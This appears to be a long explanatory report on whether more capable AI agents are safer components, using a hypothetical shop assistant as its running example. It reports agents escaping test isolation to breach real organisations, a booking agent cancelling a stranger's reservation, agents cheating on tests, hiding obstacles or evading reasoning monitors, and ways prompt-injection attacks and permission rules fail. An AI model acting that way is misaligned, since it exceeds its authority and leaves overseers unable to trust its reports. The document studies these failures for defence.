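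| Anthropic's test machines | Retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network | The machines had no internet access | Models entered the systems of three real organisations | About three months for the earliest case |
| Gym booking | Move a user up a waiting list | Customers would cancel only their own reservations | A stranger lost first place in the queue | None for the user, whom the agent told at once |
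| Police tip | Invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages | Practice on live websites would be harmless | A police website received a false tip about an unsolved murder | 81 days until the police learned of it |

The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed new capability. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation of its test machines, but the isolation failed because the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company describing an unprecedented incident with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

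Poor oversight made the problem worse. An OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know the significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI's monitors, which read the reasoning of many of its other agents, did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that, had they covered the tests, they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has since acknowledged that testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*).

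Anthropic's incidents mainly show poor security. A misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner left the machines connected to the internet, and the models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, to enter real systems. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The model had been told it had no internet access, and it treated what it found as part of a simulation. Anthropic therefore judged in July that the harness and its operation were more at fault than the model.

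Later findings show that the false instructions do not fully explain the model's behaviour, although a correct configuration would have prevented the harm. When Anthropic's researchers altered the record of a run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. A larger search has also raised the number of known incidents from three to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

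The gym's missing check was also poor security, and any competent programmer could have exploited it. Willison (2026) notes that the agent ran Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about six months old. The agent changed who could find the flaw, since its user had not been looking for one. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent had already exploited a flaw to reserve classes for him months further ahead than the gym allowed. After it removed the stranger, he told it to undo the removal, but it could not, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

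Designers of a booking site could once assume that most customers would use only the buttons on the screen. This was an inability assumption about other people's software, and it stopped being true even though the site had not changed. The shop is in the same position as the gym whenever a customer sends an agent to chase a refund, even if the customer means no harm.

Submitting the false police tip required no new ability, since simple programs have long been able to fill in web forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, submitted it through a Philadelphia police website on July 18. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. They learned of it when Anthropic notified them, on October 7 according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.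 The failure was in a test that let a model act on live websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

Those affected often noticed nothing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, but the police did not spot the false tip, and neither of the two breached organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by late July had detected the activity. If the shop's assistant harms somebody outside the company, the shop cannot count on that person to notice and report it.

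### Old faults and new abilities

In September 2026, before the police tip became public, Lu and Bengio sorted the year's failures into ten types. Their table also covers an AISI test in which an agent that was deliberately given internet access tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The version below gives one example of each type.

| Failure | Where it mainly arises | Example |
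|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Model | The gym agent gained a place by cancelling somebody else's |
| Deception | Model | AISI's agent invented people to support its code |
| Uncontrolled coordination | Model and system | OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and divided up the work |
| Unclear limits on the task | Model and system | AISI's agent treated an unrelated project as a permitted target |
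| Failure to stop or ask a person | Model and system | An older Claude model continued after recognising that its target was probably real |
| Failed isolation | System | Anthropic's test machines could reach the internet |
| Excessive or poorly defined access | System | The gym agent could use functions that the website did not show to customers |
| Weak authentication | System | Claude models entered services that had weak passwords or none |
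| Weak authorisation | System | The booking service did not check who owned a reservation |
| Inadequate monitoring | System | OpenAI saw warning signs in May but did not grasp the wider risk until July |

Five of the ten are faults of the system alone, and most of these are familiar from ordinary computer security. A stronger model makes it more likely that somebody's agent will find and exploit a missing ownership check that was already there. Coordination among hundreds of agents is different because it depends on abilities that have only recently appeared.

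These cases cannot show how common such failures are. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened in hacking tests without the safeguards that released products have, so harm was more likely than in ordinary use. The cases do suggest that the shop should first fix plain faults, such as an order-lookup tool that does not check who is asking. Until the developers fix that fault, every stronger model makes it more dangerous, whether the shop, a customer or an attacker uses the model.

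## Are stronger models safer components?

There is a good argument that a stronger model is a safer component. It understands instructions better, including those that restrict it, so it is more likely to keep following the shop's rule against discussing other people's orders throughout a long conversation. It makes fewer mistakes with amounts and order numbers. It may also be better at recognising manipulation, since that depends on working out who wrote a piece of text and what they wanted. If the argument holds, each upgrade makes the shop's system somewhat safer, and its designers could use a model's general benchmark scores as a rough guide to how far to trust it.

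Some evidence suggests that stronger models are safer components. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to make agents follow planted instructions. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against stronger models, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, the strongest, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku, the weakest. When the researchers later reran 2,679 attacks that had worked in the competition, 45% succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because some of the attacks came from people who had been attacking the older one.

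### Resistance to planted instructions

Comparisons between companies are less encouraging. The competition's organisers built 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a website. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work by typing commands on a computer. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) installed OpenClaw, the agent software from the gym case, on a real machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. The percentages from these studies are hardly comparable, because each study counts something different as a successful attack.

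| Study | Size | What counts as success | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026 | 464 people, about 272,000 attempts, 13 models | In most scenarios, the agent takes the harmful action and its final reply gives no sign of it | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Zhao and colleagues, May 2026 | 169 cases, 5 models | The planted text affects what the agent does, and the attacker's goal comes about | 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 29.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
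| Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026 | 26,220 attacks on undefended agents, 19 models | An AI judge finds that the planted text influenced the agent's actions or decisions | 3.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 41.9% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview) |

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam. The correlation was −0.31, so higher-scoring models tended to resist slightly better. The exam score accounts for about 10% of the variation between models (the square of the correlation). The result is not statistically significant (p = 0.3). If ability and resistance were unrelated, 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten. But 13 models are too few to rule out a much closer link, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar correlation of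 −0.28, using a different exam and a largely different set of models.

Exam scores are a poor guide to how well an individual model resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In the INFUSE tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate step and carried them out alongside the user's request. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user would usually have seen good work and had no reason to look further.

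The lowest rates also need careful reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.2% in INFUSE because a cost limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as evidence of robustness. When they used a program instead of an AI judge, it found concrete traces of harm in 11.4% of that model's runs. The competition's figures exclude harmful actions that the agent revealed in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the test for concealment. The 16% is more relevant to a shop whose agent wrongly pays refunds, because the shop loses the money whether or not the agent conceals the payment.

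An attacker can also keep trying. Successes in the competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, even against the most resistant models. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than 60% chance of at least one success after 11 attempts at the highest success rate in the table's first row, and after 200 at the lowest. Needing about 17 times as many attempts is a considerable obstacle, but if the price of a given level of ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, automated attempts will be 17 times cheaper in a little over a year. Real attackers would probably succeed less often than these rates suggest, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack.

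The harness explains some of the failures that a better model did not prevent. In LivePI, all 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against all five models. Zhao and colleagues traced this partly to OpenClaw, which gives the model messages from anyone in a group under the same label as the owner's requests. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 of the 169 cases, and 15 of those were group chats, so correcting the label might remove most of its failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 50 cases, 35 of them through other channels, so the same repair would help it much less. The choice of model made a large difference when the planted text was in a document on the machine. Those attacks never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 but succeeded half the time against the Chinese model GLM-5.

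Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of the harness by repeating 456 successful attacks on the same models inside Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 22% worked again. Some of the drop would occur in any repeat, because models do not behave identically each time, but the result is still a reason to distrust any robustness figure measured in a harness unlike the shop's own.

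### Unsafe outcomes with a robot arm

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (November 2026) connected Codex to a robot arm and found that a model did more harm at its stronger setting. The agent views the scene through a camera and writes the code that moves the arm, without any training on that robot. They tested it on 36 simulated tasks with three OpenAI models, running one of them, GPT-6 Astra, at three levels of reasoning effort. Between 72% and 94% of episodes ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and the effort. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any episode.

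The study calls these outcomes "attack success", but many of them involved no attacker. The published percentages imply that 17 of the 36 tasks were harmless requests that happened to be dangerous in the scene, such as wiping a power strip when the cloth was wet. In another 8, the user wanted something harmful, and 11 involved planted instructions. Writing a profanity on a whiteboard counts as much as creating a fire hazard. The researchers also chose every task because it could go wrong, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary tasks would end badly.

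GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of episodes at low effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. The low and medium results differ by a single task, but the rise at high effort is harder to dismiss. The agent never refused, so it avoided harm only when it tried a task and failed. Such failures prevented harm in 28% of episodes at low effort but only 6% at high effort, when the model thought for longer. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm, and the harm occurred all five times. In one of them, the agent rubbed a wet tissue over a bare memory module that was clearly visible to its camera.

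One of the other models, GPT-6.1 Terra, reached an unsafe outcome in 80% of the robot tasks. Later in November, it was the hardest of 24 models to break in a contest run by Gray Swan, the security company that also hosted the earlier competition. It failed in 0.3% of attempts, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A model can evidently be very good at resisting hostile messages and still fail to notice that a cloth is wet, so "robustness" is too broad a term for a specification.

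### Cheating when nobody is attacking

The tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes in cheating tampering with the program that marks the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. The table gives the average share of runs in which agents cheated, across 25 scenarios. The figures for the Claude and Grok models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

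| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results give more support to the hopeful argument, since the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both cheat rarely. But one of them cheats five times as often as the other. A buyer who judged a model only by the company that made it could also be badly wrong, because cheating rates for the Google models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Even Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from November, differ by a factor of more than two.

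Measured rates of cheating also depend on the task and how it is worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra had to show its own ability at chess, and it used a chess program in all 20 attempts without disclosing it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", the model did not use the program in any of five attempts and lost every game. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that some of what testers record as cheating is a reasonable reading of a vague instruction.

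Tests on hacking exercises, where bending rules is part of the skill, produce much higher rates of cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's finding that all five leading models it tested cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 exercises. Under ordinary instructions, cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes, and without those passes the average score fell from 41.5% to 26.1%. Benchmarks that do not check for cheating count it as ability, which is a problem for anyone who relies on their scores. Strict warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models.

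*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports mixed results from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, it scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. If the shop's assistant could not open a customer's photograph of a broken kettle and decided the claim without saying so, staff would have no reason to check. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but the shop would have to write and test its own instructions. The model's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also reports that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and that it showed more signs of knowing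 it was being tested, which makes good scores harder to interpret.

An agent that rarely cheats when tested alone may cheat often in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The shop's assistants read one another's notes on customers' records, so one improper refund could become an example for the rest, and tests of isolated assistants would not measure this effect.

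### Training or capability?

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its raw ability does, because models with similar exam scores differ widely in robustness while models from the same family tend to be similar. This is plausible, since a developer can train a model specifically to ignore planted instructions, and a chemistry or physics exam does not test for that. But the studies could observe only each model's developer and behavior. None varied the training while holding ability fixed, so "training" here includes any difference between families other than exam scores.

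Another reading is that capability itself makes models more dangerous. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in the tool documentation that agents read, and found that the most capable of eight models were often the most vulnerable. They argue that a model that diligently follows complex instructions will also follow malicious ones, while a weaker model may "fail safely" because it cannot complete the steps. Their ranking is open to question because they treat GPT-4o as the leader in reasoning, although the eight included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, both newer models designed for reasoning. Even the least vulnerable model, Qwen3 32B, carried out the attack 72% of the time. It also completed 98% of users' legitimate requests, so it was hardly too weak to follow instructions.

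The two readings are compatible if they describe different parts of the same calculation:

chance of harm = chance that the model goes along × chance that it then succeeds

Going along includes failing to notice a danger as well as obeying an attacker. Training can greatly reduce how often a model goes along, and better understanding may help, but general ability tends to raise how often it completes what it attempts. Suppose the shop's old model goes along with 10% of fraudulent requests and completes half of those, so 5% succeed. A new model that is equally easy to fool but completes 95% of what it attempts would let 9.5% succeed. To be no worse than the old model, it would have to go along with only about 5.3%. In the robot study, the models went along every time, so any improvement in skill led directly to more harm. The Claude 4.5 models in the competition went along so rarely that the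 strongest model was also the safest.

### What an architect can infer from a general score

A high general score is good evidence that a model will do useful work, and it gives some idea of how much harm the model could do if it went along with a bad request. It is weak evidence of how often the model will go along with one. The shop should expect two models with similar scores to differ in how well they resist bad requests, possibly by several times, and should look for test results on the failures it cares about.

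Such results are becoming easier to find, but they are still incomplete. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that scores safety separately from intelligence. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones, so a model cannot get a high score by refusing everything. The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including help with weapons and offensive hacking. It leaves for later versions malicious tool calls and the disclosure of personal data, which are close to what the shop fears most. The index also tests closed models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety filters, so a shop that adds filters to an open-weight model might get safer results than the model's score suggests.

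If ten messages a day to the shop's assistant contain an attack, a success rate of 0.5% means about one successful attack every 20 days, and 8.5% means nearly one a day. That difference justifies choosing the more resistant model, even if it costs somewhat more or has a slightly lower general score. At either rate, the shop will pay some false refunds within a month, so it has to set the refund limit assuming that some attacks will succeed.

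## What happens when the model takes over work that other components used to do?

Each stronger model gives developers a reason to remove parts of the harness. Many of those parts make up for something an earlier model did badly, and once a new model does it well, deleting them makes the product cheaper and sometimes better. But the parts that restrict the model, such as the shop's refund limit, often sit in the same code, so a developer clearing out old workarounds can easily delete one of them too.

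### The moving boundary

Lu and colleagues expect the boundary between components' responsibilities to keep moving. They use "responsibilities" to mean the actions, decisions and pieces of knowledge that some component has to maintain. They expect AI systems to pass through three stages.

In the first stage, which they described in 2024 as the present, a system combines many narrow AI models, each trained for one task, with ordinary software. A shop at this stage might use one model to sort customers' messages by topic, another to translate them and a third to score refund claims for fraud, while hand-written code applies the refund policy.

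In the second stage, five years on, one foundation model connects the remaining narrow models and the ordinary software. *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes four services such a connector can provide. The model communicates when it extracts an order number from a customer's message and passes it to another program. It coordinates when it works out that the order lookup must come before the refund. It converts when it turns "my kettle came in pieces" into the fields of a returns form. It facilitates when it helps the other parts work together, for instance by summarising what they did.

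They offer two possibilities for the third stage, ten years on. Several foundation models might work in a chain, with one handling text, another images and another sound, or a single very large model might do nearly everything. A builder can replace one model in a chain without changing the others. A single model may perform better because it learned from many kinds of data together, but it can make the builder dependent on one supplier.

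Lu and colleagues add that a model sometimes takes over only half of a component's work, while the rest stays outside the model. This split matters a good deal for safety.

### The forecast and the systems of 2026

The connector stage has arrived well within the five years. The shop's assistant provides all four services, and no separate program sorts or translates its messages. Parts of the third stage have arrived too. A single model can read both text and images, and many agents hand work to subagents, which are new runs of a model, each with a narrower job. Agents and subagents form a kind of chain, though builders divide it by task rather than by type of data.

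Builders have also been removing components at the rate the forecast implies. Bowne-Anderson reports, in an essay republished by O'Reilly, that the company behind the agent Manus redesigned it five times in a year. The coding tool Amp dropped its separate planning mode once models could reliably follow an instruction to plan without editing. An engineer at Amp calls this the Kirby effect, after the video-game character who swallows opponents and gains their abilities. Claude Code and Codex still have a separate planning mode.

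Coding agents still use ordinary software, however. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts 43 tools in Claude Code and 25 to 30 in Codex. Claude Code passes a requested action through three layers of permission checks and Codex through four. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls the code that does such work a deterministic control plane, meaning that the same request under the same policy always gets the same decision. If a model took over this work, the builder would lose that guarantee.

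Many companies also keep the model's role small on purpose. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of the 20 agents it examined in depth followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. In its survey, 68% of agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. The figures are a year old, and some teams will have relaxed these limits since. But the teams chose these designs for control and reliability, which a more capable model doesn't automatically provide.

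Language models have nevertheless begun to take over work in the control layer, where they serve as one of Claude Code's three permission layers and one of Codex's four. Lu and colleagues think that models will eventually absorb most components in every layer of their architecture, including the layer that contains guardrails, risk assessment and logging. Yet when they describe a future system built on a single large model, they keep continuous risk assessment outside the model. They don't give a rule in either passage for deciding what should stay outside.

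### Small components and stable interfaces

Lu and colleagues recommend two long-established software engineering patterns for coping with a boundary that keeps moving. The microkernel pattern gives small responsibilities to separate components, so that a change affects only one of them. Suppose the shop has a single returns program that reads the claim, applies the policy, works out the amount, checks it against the limit and pays. When a new model becomes better at reading claims, the developers have to edit the same code that checks the limit. If each step is a separate component, they can delete the one that reads claims without touching the one that checks the limit.

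The drawback of small components is that they have to communicate, which adds overhead, and that people find it harder to understand how they work together. The shop's double refund, for example, came from a gap between two sets of records.

The adapter pattern puts a stable interface around a part that changes. Suppose the foundation model replaces the narrow model that scored claims for fraud. The payment program still sends a structured record and needs a number from 0 to 100 in return. An adapter converts the record into text for the model and the model's answer into a number, so nobody has to rewrite the payment program.

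An adapter is another part to maintain, and it can hide important changes in the model's output. The payment program still receives a number, but a claim that used to score 70 might now score 55. If the program sends every claim above 60 to staff, fewer claims will reach them, and no error message will appear. The adapter preserves only the format of the score, so someone still has to check what the scores mean after each change of model.

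Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that uses both ideas. In the first design, the harness (the loop that calls the model), the log, and the model's working files shared one container, an isolated environment for running programs. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then separated the harness, the log, and the sandbox where the model's code runs. The harness now reaches any sandbox through one call that takes a name and an input and returns text, so engineers can replace each part without disturbing the others.

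The separation cut the median wait for the model's first output by roughly 60%, because the loop now starts a container only when a task needs one. Smaller components therefore need not add the overhead that Lu and colleagues expect, at least where the old design made every task wait for parts it never used.

### Parts of a harness that go stale

Anthropic wrote in a March 2026 engineering account that every component in a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do, and that this assumption may be wrong from the start and can quickly become outdated as models improve.

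The clearest example concerns the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. On long tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached what it took to be the limit. Anthropic's engineers tried having it summarise earlier work and carry on, but that was not enough, so they added context resets. The harness cleared the window completely and started a fresh agent, which read a handover note describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets solved the problem but made every run more complex, slower and more expensive. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not finish early, so the engineers removed the resets.

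It is hard to tell by inspection which components a system no longer needs. An engineer made radical cuts to a three-agent harness for building software, but could not match its earlier performance or tell which missing part was responsible. The engineer then removed one component at a time and checked the result. After the release of Opus 4.6, the harness no longer had to divide the work into short stages, and the model built a music program in a session that ran coherently for over two hours. The engineer kept the planning agent because the model attempted too little without it.

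The third agent, which tested the finished program, was no longer needed for tasks that the new model did reliably alone, but it still helped on harder work. In the music program, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. When a new model arrives, a component like this stops being worth running for easy cases first. The shop might therefore keep a second check on complicated warranty claims long after dropping it for broken kettles.

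Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (April 2026) adds measurements on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web. Harnesses usually feed the full result of every tool call back to the model. When Opus 4.6 could write code to filter the results first, its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. In another comparison, models summarised their earlier work when the context window filled up. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% no matter how much room it had for this, while in the same set-up Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. A harness that chose what Opus 4.6 should read and remember, as earlier models required, would probably have limited its accuracy.

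*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a less regular pattern. It tested ten open-weight models in a minimal harness and in OpenCode, a full, commercial-style harness. When the models repaired existing software, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 percentage points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. But when they built whole programs from scratch, only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode. The repair tasks are well known, so developers may have trained their models for them, which would also reduce the models' need for help from the harness.

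*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses on problems that require searching long collections of text. The best harness raised the weak model Qwen3.8-27B from 0% to 38.5% but raised GPT-5.6 Sol only from 60% to 68%. OpenCode reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 44% to zero when the task was to find pairs of programs that behave identically, while a simpler harness raised it from 44% to 100% when the task was to find memos that contradict the rest. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 completed between 69.8% and 92.3% of tasks depending on the harness, a wider spread than for its predecessor.

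So harnesses still matter with strong models, but different parts of them are useful. Testing is needed to find which parts now hold the model back. All the results above come from tests of how much work gets done.

### Compensating components and authority limits

The claim that every component encodes an assumption about the model's weaknesses is too broad. A ceiling on the shop's daily refunds exists because the shop cannot afford to lose more than a certain amount in a day, however capable the model is. *Agent Harness Design* tells builders to ask what they can stop doing, and applies the question to "structure or boundaries". It also recommends firm boundaries for security, so it plainly isn't advising builders to delete them all, but a developer who took the slogan literally could remove the ceiling.

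The solution is to distinguish compensating components from authority limits. A compensating component makes up for a weakness in the model, and developers may remove it once the model no longer has that weakness. An authority limit restricts what the model is allowed to do, and greater capability is not a reason to remove it.

To tell them apart, the shop can write down the reason for each part and ask whether that reason would still hold if the model never made a mistake. "The model forgets the start of long conversations" would not hold, but "Staff decide on large refunds" would, because it describes who has the right to decide.

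| Part of the shop's assistant | Reason for it | Class | When a better model arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart of long conversations from a summary | The model lost track after many messages | Compensating | Test without it |
| Checklist of steps for each complaint | The model skipped steps | Compensating | Test without it |
| Second model that checks replies for wrong dates and prices | The model misquoted them | Compensating | Keep it for the cases that still go wrong |
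| Ceiling on total refunds per day | The shop cannot afford a larger loss | Authority limit | Keep |
| Staff approval for refunds above $50 | The owner reserves these decisions for staff | Authority limit | Keep, unless the owner decides to delegate them |
| Automatic filling in of the customer's number | The model mistyped long numbers, and no customer may see another's orders | Both | Split |

The daily ceiling on refunds would be useful even with a perfect model, because it limits wrong refunds that have causes outside the model, such as a stale database. A shop also cannot find out that its model is perfect, least of all from a general benchmark score. Keeping a ceiling that the shop never reaches has almost no downside.

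Staff approval makes honest customers wait, so the owner may reasonably raise the threshold from $50 to $100. The owner should do so based on evidence about losses and a decision to accept more of them, not just because the new model is smarter.

Developers cannot make this distinction using ordinary performance tests. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a harness for simulated office work, with code that checks every proposed action against company policy. When they removed the check, the agent still completed 80% of its tasks, so a developer who looked only at completion would have concluded that the check was unnecessary. But the share of runs that complied with the policy fell from 95% to 90%. With 20 test tasks, that difference is a single run, so the result is more useful as an illustration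 of the problem than as a measurement of it.

Their results for GPT-5.6 Terra are more striking. Without the harness, the model completed 11 of 20 tasks, 7 of them within the policy. With the harness in its initial form, it completed only 7, all within the policy, and the cost of the runs doubled. By the usual measures of success and cost, the harness made things worse. It also stopped every policy violation, of which there had been at least one in 5 of the 20 runs. (It contained more than the policy check, so the check may not deserve all the credit.)

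Components that compensate for a model's weaknesses can matter for safety too. The largest drop came when Gao and colleagues removed a store of facts about hidden side effects, such as a change to one record that silently alters another. The completion rate fell from 80% to 55%, and the share of runs that stayed within the policy fell from 95% to 85%. A future model might work out such side effects unaided, and the component could then be removed. The shop should therefore test whether removing any component increases rule-breaking, as well as whether it reduces completed work.

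That requires a record of what the agent did during the task. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) logged every tool call, file access and message in 210 tasks across ten configurations. Agents that completed a task did not reliably stay within their permissions, and a correct final answer could follow unauthorised access. Violations also accumulated as runs got longer, which is concerning when each new model can work for longer than the last.

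Some developers now let software revise its own harness, which makes the separation more urgent. A program that deletes whatever lowers its score will eventually try to delete a limit. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) concludes that such a harness must never control its own permission boundaries, grading or audit logs.

### Splitting a part that does both jobs

The last row of the table is the most dangerous because half of its justification does expire. Bowne-Anderson describes a real health company's assistant whose software fills in the user's identity directly instead of having the model supply it. Suppose the shop does the same because its original developer wanted to stop the model from mistyping twelve-digit customer numbers. Two years later, another developer notices that the new model copies such numbers perfectly and lets it supply them, so that it can handle customers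 with two accounts. From then on, a customer who gets the assistant to use somebody else's number can read that person's orders and home address.

The shop can avoid this by dividing the part in two before any upgrade:

1. A convenience feature suggests which account and order the customer probably means. It compensates for the model's mistakes, and the developers may delete it when the model no longer makes them.
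2. The order service takes the customer's identity from the login and refuses any order that belongs to somebody else, whatever number the model sends. It is an authority limit, and it stays.

The developers can check the second half without a model. They log in as one customer, request another's order and confirm that the service refuses. They should also run this test after deleting the first half, because a limit that has never had to block a request may not work.

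Some limits on what a model is allowed to do also depend on assumptions about what it can't do. In the first version of Anthropic's hosted service, code written by the model ran in the same container as access tokens, the digital keys that let a program use other services. An attacker who planted an instruction only had to get the model to read its own environment. The obvious fix was to narrow what each token allowed, but *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that this assumes the model can do little with a limited token. Because a more capable model might do more with one, Anthropic instead moved the tokens where the model's code could not reach them. For many tools, a separate program now fetches the token from a vault and makes the call.

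### What disappears with a typed tool

An authority limit can also stop working without being removed, because the model has begun to act by another route. The assistant's refund tool is typed, meaning each request has named fields of a fixed kind, such as order 4182, amount $35, and reason "broken". The harness can compare the amount with the limit, send it to staff for approval, and log it in a form an accountant can read.

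Now suppose the developers replace a dozen such tools with a general command line, where the model can run any program. This makes sense because models use the command line well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record on a software-repair test in late 2024 using only a command line and a text editor. A command line also lets the model combine steps in ways no designer foresaw. To pay a refund, it writes a short script that looks up the order, works out the amount and contacts the payment company.

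*Agent Harness Design* explains that the harness then receives only a string of text, which has the same form whether the command lists files or pays out money. The rule that compared the amount with $50 cannot be applied, because the harness no longer receives the amount separately. The figure may not appear in the command at all, because the script calculates it while running. The log records only that a script ran and finished without errors, so a shop that wanted to know how many kettles it refunded in March would have to work this out from the payment company's statements.

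Rules that search the text of a command are a poor substitute. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code calls them "fragile" when they try to restrict a command's arguments. A rule meant to limit downloads to one website fails if the command puts an option before the address, stores the address in a variable or follows a redirect from another site. Slides from a UT Austin course add that such rules govern the model's tool calls but not the processes a command starts, so a permitted script can do things that no rule checks.

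*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) proposes leaving out dangerous tools. An agent that sees a forbidden tool can argue for using it or probe the rules for exceptions, but it can't request a file write if it has no tool for writing files. This is sound advice as long as the agent has no general tool that can do the same work. If the shop removes the refund tool but leaves the assistant a command line on the machine that holds the payment key, the assistant can still pay refunds, now without a limit or a useful log.

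Typed tools do not guarantee good rules either. Claude Code can block a tool call when a field has a particular value, but the rule doesn't apply if the model leaves the field out, and it may miss another name for the same thing. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that permissions should depend on a call's arguments, the sensitivity of the data and the likely side effects as well as on the tool's name. A rule based only on the tool's name would treat a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund the same way. A typed tool provides the information that a sensible rule needs, whether the harness applies the rule itself or passes the request to a reference monitor, a separate component that allows or refuses each action under a fixed policy.

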